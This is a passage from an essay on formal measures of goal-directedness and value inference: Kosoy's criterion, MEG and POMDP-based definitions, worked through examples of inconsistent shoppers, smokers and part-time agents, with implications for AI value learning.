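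Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily remove a bias from the inferred goal, either. In an open-ended world of ever more complicated prices, a series of shoppers could become ever more skilful yet all pay more whenever they are tired. Some fixed program will save as much as any of them because it never gets tired. If that program takes 500 bits, the shoppers' scores for thrift can't exceed 485, while their scores for thrift except when tired can keep rising. In the limit the goal may well be nearly unique, as Kosoy conjectured, but it would then include the bias. Near-uniqueness would therefore be welcome only for agents whose mistakes disappear as they become more capable.

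### Learning about one's own mistakes

Kosoy thinks human irrationality is largely of this harmless kind. She suspects much of the behavioural economics research on it doesn't replicate. She also points out that we recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and that we behave differently after learning about it, unless it is too minor to be worth the effort. She therefore attributes irrationality to some combination of limited computation or information, errors that vanish in the limit, and random noise or other effects that aren't part of the person's thinking. In her view, we can speak of human values as astronomers speak of the sun's centre of mass, which isn't perfectly well defined, because it isn't clear which particles belong to the sun, but is good enough for many purposes.

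The shopper who ignores delivery charges fits this account well. The tired shopper fits it if tiredness interferes with her thinking from outside, but we can't tell from her purchases alone whether it does.

Kosoy's remark about learning suggests a test. Suppose a friend goes through the tired shopper's receipts with her, and over the next 100 purchases she is tired ten times but makes no mistakes. The criterion can already take this into account, because a policy includes responses to being told things. Over all 200 purchases, she makes ten mistakes by the standard of thrift and ten by that of the goal with the exception. Both goals have the same g under the even baseline, and thrift scores 12 bits higher.

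However, the goal "pay more when tired, until someone points it out" fits all 200 purchases. If the extra clause takes 8 bits, this goal scores 165, compared with 130.6 for thrift. Under the simplicity-weighted baseline, all three goals have the same limit of about 2. An observer can always move a new clause from the planner to the reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests.

The test works only if what people do after learning of a mistake shows what they wanted all along. We can build this assumption into the even-baseline calculation by scoring only the second hundred purchases. Thrift then scores 85, the goal with the exception 28.9, and the goal with the further clause 65. If she had carried on as before, the goal with the exception would have scored highest, by 73 to 40.9. The test seems close to how we ordinarily decide whether a friend has a bad habit or an odd taste.

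It can still go wrong, because some biases persist after being pointed out. A man who always underestimates how long a job will take may keep doing so after years of reminders, but that doesn't mean he likes being late.

What people accept as a mistake also depends on what others tell them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of rational choice. The participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A persuasive friend might therefore convince the shopper that a real preference is a mistake.

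Another participant in the debate about Occam's razor suggested using what people say about themselves, such as "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now". Armstrong replied that such a statement is a speech act, and that we need further assumptions to decide whether the speaker is telling the truth. If the shopper complains every time she overpays, she may be thrifty, or she may enjoy both paying more and complaining about it.

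Evidence from inside her head could do more to distinguish the two goals. Suppose a brain scan shows that she mixes up the two prices when she is tired, and then buys from the seller she thinks is cheaper. We can now draw the boundary further in, much as we did for the shopper with poor eyesight, so that her inputs are the prices as she perceives them. Her policy is always to buy whatever looks cheaper. If she believes that her perceptions are accurate, thrift scores 85 under the even baseline, less a few bits for that belief, and the goal with the exception scores at most 73. The simplicity-weighted baseline no longer gives a tie either, because the 17-bit rule now serves both goals as well as she does. The limits are 2 for thrift and −10 for the goal with the exception. If the scan showed instead that she perceives the prices correctly and pays more anyway, the original scores would stand.

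To use such a scan, the observer has to know which brain activity represents the price she perceives. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it would not, unless one also had a function that maps a snapshot of the brain to the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

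## A system that pursues a goal only part of the time

The tired shopper made mistakes in a tenth of her purchases, but a system can also drop a goal for much longer. Suppose it makes 200 choices between two options, serves a goal perfectly in the first 100 and chooses at random in the other 100. About half of the random choices will serve the goal by luck, so it gets about 150 of the 200 right.

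We again assume that it takes 15 bits to describe the goal and 17 to describe the policy of always pursuing it. Restricting the goal or the policy to the first 100 choices adds 10 bits, and listing 100 random choices takes 105 bits.

| Goal | K(U) | g, even baseline | A, even baseline | Highest possible A, simplicity-weighted baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the goal throughout | 15 | 41.1 | 26.1 | about 2 |
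| Serve it in the first 100 choices only | 25 | 100 | 75 | about −8 |
| Serve it in the first 100, then make exactly these choices | 130 | 200 | 70 | about 2 |
| Anything will do | 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

Under the even baseline, the restricted goal scores 49 bits better than the unrestricted one, so the criterion counts a part-time agent as a full-time agent that doesn't care about half of its choices. This would hold even if the restriction took 58 bits to state. With a 10-bit restriction, the two goals score about the same when only four of the 200 choices are random.

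*Measuring Goal-Directedness* leads to the same ranking. By our calculation, its measure, MEG, is 37.7 bits for the unrestricted goal and 100 bits for the restricted one, no matter how long the description of the restriction is.

The simplicity-weighted baseline reverses the order of the two goals. The 17-bit rule that serves the goal all the time also serves it in the first 100 choices, so g is limited to about 17 for both goals. The restriction to those choices only makes the second goal's description longer.

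The restricted goal again scores higher than the unrestricted one if the system's work takes skill. In the earlier shopping task with small print, a crude 20-bit rule is right 95 times out of 100. Over 200 choices, the crude rule gets 190 right and the system gets 150, so the unrestricted goal can score at most 20 − 15 = 5. In the first 100 choices, though, the system makes no errors and the crude rule makes five. A program can match the system there by adding a list of those five errors to the crude rule, which takes about 52.8 bits in total. If no shorter program matches it, the restricted goal can score up to 27.8.

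### Asleep or lapsing

A sleeping person can fairly be described as indifferent, up to a point. How a thrifty man tosses and turns at night is no evidence of his attitude to money, so the restricted goal rightly leaves it out. But leaving out his behavior at night is different from leaving out everything that happens at night. An AI that served a goal of the second kind might let a burglar take his savings at three in the morning. We can't tell the two goals apart from the 200 choices unless some of the daytime choices affect the night, as locking the front door does.

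Real sleepers also mostly lie still, which counts as an achievement under the even baseline. If the man lies still at all 100 steps of the night, the goal "save money by day and lie still by night" has a g of 200. Subtracting its 35 bits leaves a score of 165, compared with 75 for the goal that is indifferent at night. The same problem arose with the idle watchman, and the simplicity-weighted baseline removes it in the same way.

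Indifference is a worse description of someone who cares but lapses. Suppose a man is trying to give up smoking. Over several weeks, he turns down 80 cigarettes during the day and walks past 20 shops without buying a packet for the evening. In the evenings, friends offer him 100 cigarettes and he accepts half.

The goal "don't smoke during the day" doesn't explain why he walks past the shops, since he would have smoked those cigarettes in the evening. Its g is 80, so at 25 bits it scores 55. A goal that counts all his daytime choices against smoking, including those that concern the evening, has a g of 100 and scores 75. By this criterion, then, he cares during the day about smoking in the evening. But he still counts as not caring once evening comes, and most of his friends would disagree with that.

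They might point out that he tries again after every lapse. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) uses this kind of evidence. In one test, a language model has to build a tower from 15 blocks, but the tower collapses at a height fixed in advance, and the model can then give up or start again. In another, the model estimates a block's height from as many measurements as it likes, and each further measurement is less likely to change the estimate. The paper uses the number of measurements to gauge goal-directedness. It notes that a language model can get stuck repeating the same output, so the test doesn't separate habit from deliberate effort. The smoker's fresh starts raise the same doubt if he makes one every Monday without thinking about it.

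One could also describe his goal as dormant. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) divides an agent's behaviour into episodes. An episode begins when an intention becomes active and ends when the agent satisfies, suspends or inhibits it, or when the intention goes dormant again. Waiting and deliberate restraint also count as behaviour. On this account, the sleeper still has his intention to save money while he sleeps, and the smoker may still have his in the evening. Kosoy's criterion has no term for an intention that a system has but isn't acting on. Such an intention can affect the result only through the policy, for example if the sleeper would get up at the sound of breaking glass.

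### One goal on weekdays, another at weekends

A system may also pursue a goal all the time but change which goal it pursues. For example, a shopper makes 20 two-way choices a day. From Monday to Friday she always buys the cheaper item, and at weekends she always buys the one made nearer home. Each goal takes 15 bits to describe, and the rule for switching by the calendar takes another 10. In half of the choices, the same item serves both goals.

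We can describe her in at least three ways. She may have one combined goal with a clause about the day of the week. She may be two agents, one that exists on weekdays and one that exists at weekends. Or she may contain two parts that exist all week, each with its own boundary, and a switch that determines which of them controls her purchases. The table gives the even-baseline figures for one week.

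| Description | Bits for goals | g | g − K(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrift all week | 15 | 60.3 | 45.3 |
| Thrift on weekdays, anything will do at weekends | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| One combined goal | 40 | 140 | 100 |
| Two agents in time | 15 and 15 | 100 and 40 | 85 and 25 |
| Two parts with separate boundaries | 15 and 15 | 100 and 40 | 85 and 25 |

(The thrifty part gets no credit for weekends because nothing it does then affects what she spends.)

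The criterion scores one boundary at a time, so the combined goal scores highest, with 100 bits. Adding up the scores of two agents gives 110. The extra 10 bits appear because the criterion counts the information about when to switch if it is in the combined goal, but not if it is in the two agents' boundaries or the two parts' wiring. If we count it in every case, all three descriptions are the same length.

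Over a year, a recurring goal takes fewer bits to state if we attribute it to one agent than if we count a new agent at every change of goal. The system makes 7,280 choices in 52 weeks. Treating it as one agent with a combined goal takes 40 bits, which leaves a score of 7,240. Treating it as a chain of 104 short-lived agents means stating a goal 104 times, which takes 1,560 bits and leaves a score of 5,720.

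Under the simplicity-weighted baseline, the calendar adds the same length to the policy and the combined goal, so it cancels. If each rule takes 17 bits, the limit is 44 − 40 = 4 for the combined goal and 2 for an agent that pursues either goal all week. When the goals take skill, the limit for the combined goal is much higher than for either goal alone. If each goal needs a 300-bit program and the programs share nothing, the limit is 610 − 40 = 570 for the combined goal, compared with 285 for thrift all week.

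The descriptions can also make different predictions. Suppose the shopper could lock away her weekend money on Friday evening. If she had the combined goal, she would leave the money alone, because she wants to buy local things on Saturday. A weekday agent who minds what anyone spends at any time would lock it away, much as the smoker walks past the shops. One agent with a combined goal is therefore the better description if she leaves the money alone every Friday, while two agents or two parts in conflict fit better if she keeps hiding it and then searching for it.

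The choice matters in Kosoy's protocol for finding an AI's user. *PreDCA* defines the user as an "instant-agent" that precedes the AI, not as the person who goes on living afterwards. The AI works out how that agent would act in future, but what the person actually does later doesn't affect the goal. This is meant to stop the AI from changing the person's values to make them easier to satisfy. Kosoy renamed the protocol "Physicalist Superimitation" in *The learning-theoretic agenda* but kept the aim of learning and acting on the user's values.

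A single instant is enough to identify the shopper's combined goal, because her policy already specifies what she would do on any later day. The same is true of a user who has fallen asleep at the keyboard, provided that his policy includes what he would do after waking up. But suppose the AI starts on a Saturday and treats the shopper as two agents, one on weekdays and one on weekends. The protocol looks for an agent in close causal contact with the AI at startup, so it would find only the weekend agent, and the AI would buy local goods all week.

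### Criteria that ask for consistency

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, base a definition on whether beliefs and a goal fit a system's inner workings without contradiction, rather than on how well a goal predicts behaviour. They assume we know the system's internal states, how each input changes them (possibly with some randomness), and which output each state produces.

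The definition compares the system with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a decision problem in which the world has a hidden state, the agent gets only partial information about it, and each action earns a reward that depends on the hidden state. An interpretation assigns to every internal state of the system a belief, in the form of a probability for each hidden state. The system counts as solving the POMDP under two conditions:

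- Whenever an input moves the system from one internal state to another, the belief assigned to the new state is the one that Bayes' rule produces from the old belief, the action taken and the input.
- In every internal state, the output is the action that an optimal policy for the POMDP prescribes for the assigned belief.

Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with such an interpretation. The hidden states and rewards need to exist only in the interpretation. The beliefs can also be false, because the conditions require only that the system reason consistently. A person who plans perfectly for a flood that never comes would still count as an agent.

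Our part-time system can pass or fail, depending on how it produces its 100 random choices. Suppose it tosses an internal coin, so that the same state and input sometimes lead to a state that outputs "left" and sometimes to one that outputs "right". Bayes' rule gives both new states the same belief. The optimal policy prescribes one action for each belief, so both states would have to produce the same output, but they don't. This problem remains even when two actions are equally good, because the policy in the definition picks one of them. This argument is ours, and it implies that a single internal coin toss that affects the output disqualifies a system, even if the system serves its goal in the other 199 choices.

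There is an exception, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe after an event of probability zero. If the interpretation treats the input before each toss as impossible, it can assign different beliefs to the two new states. We would then have to say that, 100 times in a row, the system received an input it had considered impossible.

If the coin is outside the system and the system receives the result as an input, the system can pass, since different inputs can lead to different beliefs. It can also pass if it reads its 100 choices from a fixed internal list. Every system without internal randomness passes, because we can interpret it as believing that the world is a copy of its own internal state and as being rewarded for whatever output that state produces. The rock therefore passes as easily as the weekday and weekend shopper. The shopper also has a more natural interpretation,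 in which the day of the week is part of the hidden state.

So we can't tell from the definition alone whether the system pursues a goal half of the time. The definition gives a yes-or-no answer and doesn't penalize complexity, so it needs something like Kosoy's penalty to rule out contrived interpretations. Biehl and Virgo present it as one example of a formal definition and don't argue that all agents are rational. They add that it excludes systems that update their beliefs only approximately, which presumably include people.

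### The best a limited agent can do

*Formalising the intentional stance 1*, which Virgo also co-wrote, gives a more permissive account. It is based only on outward behaviour, and it lets an observer ascribe a goal and beliefs to a system whenever the system's behaviour is optimal for them, even if other behaviour would be just as good. The goal is always to make some event happen at least once.

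This account allows the restricted goal. If success means serving the goal in all of the first 100 choices, later choices don't affect success, so acting at random from then on is optimal. But every other way of acting in the second half is also optimal, so such a description can't single out the system's behaviour. The researchers prove that a goal and beliefs can make a behaviour uniquely optimal only if the behaviour is deterministic, and that every deterministic behaviour is uniquely optimal for some goal and beliefs.

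They also give an example of an agent that seems to have stopped trying. It succeeds at the first step nine times out of ten. At the second step, it needs action A to succeed if the first attempt succeeded, and action B if the first attempt failed, but it can't tell which happened. An agent that wants to succeed at least once should choose B, because its second action matters only if the first attempt failed. An observer who expects it to seek success at every step would think it chose the wrong second action nine times out of ten.

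Random behaviour can even be a limited agent's best option. The account allows for bounded cognition by comparing a system only with others that share some limitation, such as a lack of memory. Its example is a version of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from decision theory. In a simple form, the driver must leave the motorway at the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he leaves too early, and if he always drives on, he never leaves. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he gets home a quarter of the time, and no other rule available to him does better. Yet MEG for his behaviour is 0, as it is for the coin-flipper.

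His beliefs also don't develop in the way the account normally guarantees. Once he has driven past the first exit, the updated problem is to take the next one, but he still tosses a coin. The guarantee holds for classes of limited agents in which a member can follow one policy up to some point and another from there on. The weekday and weekend shopper needs to switch policies in this way, but the driver can't do so because he would have to remember where he is.

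So the 100 random choices might come from a system that was not pursuing its goal at the time, or from one that was doing its best without some piece of information. The smoker's friends give the second kind of explanation when they say that giving in half the time is the best he can do when he is tired. The account allows both descriptions, and its developers acknowledge that it provides no way to rank them. They suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, which they have only begun to work on.

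### In the eye of the beholder

If several descriptions fit a system, there may be no fact about which goal it has. Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard draw roughly this conclusion in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, where they treat measures of goal-directedness as measures only of how well a model fits a system.

As part of their case, they ask how we could distinguish the goal of bringing about some state of the world from the same goal with one more condition attached. A mouse that wants cheese may want this cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. They also ask whether wanting cheese tomorrow is still wanting cheese, which is close to our question about the part-time system.

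In that system, the added condition is "in the first 100 choices", and behaviour does distinguish the two goals. An agent that pursues the goal throughout and gets three choices in four right should get about 75 of its next 100 off-duty choices right, while one that is indifferent off duty should get about 50. If the agent gets exactly 50, the odds shift by nearly 1.8 million to 1 in favour of indifference. Anyone who accepts that these are the two hypotheses will reach this result, whatever programming language they use to measure description length.

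Other verdicts on the system do depend on the model. The unrestricted goal loses by 49 bits under one baseline and wins by 10 under the other, although the 200 choices are the same. A defender of the measures could reply that this dependence is at least open to inspection. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives this answer to the worry that ascribing goals is mere interpretation, arguing that the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relates it to a stated set of candidate goals. That is a good reason to use a measure, but anyone who gives it concedes much of what Rajcic and Søgaard claim. They accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions prominently and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

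We can't tell from the 200 choices whether the system is asleep or lapsing, but we might find out by setting off an alarm clock, so the answer doesn't depend on the observer. We could also look for a dormant goal inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this works, because very different internal states can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than guessing. They acknowledge that the classifier may be at fault. The result also seems to me weak evidence about a sleeper, because we could compare the sleeper's brain activity with the same brain's activity during the day.

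*A Matter of Time* (2026) holds that an organism's most basic goal, to become and remain a viable unity, arises from its own organisation, whereas a designer or observer usually assigns a machine's goal. On this view, the sleeper is still pursuing a goal, because his body keeps itself alive. But this leaves open whether he still wants to save money while he sleeps.

Rajcic and Søgaard's claim is strongest for the shopper with two goals. If she never gets a chance to interfere with her own weekends, we predict exactly the same purchases whether we describe her as one agent with a combined goal or as two agents with a calendar. The descriptions differ only in whether we count 10 bits as part of the goal or part of the boundary. No fact about her determines which description is right, yet the choice between them would determine which goal an AI started on a Saturday went on to serve.
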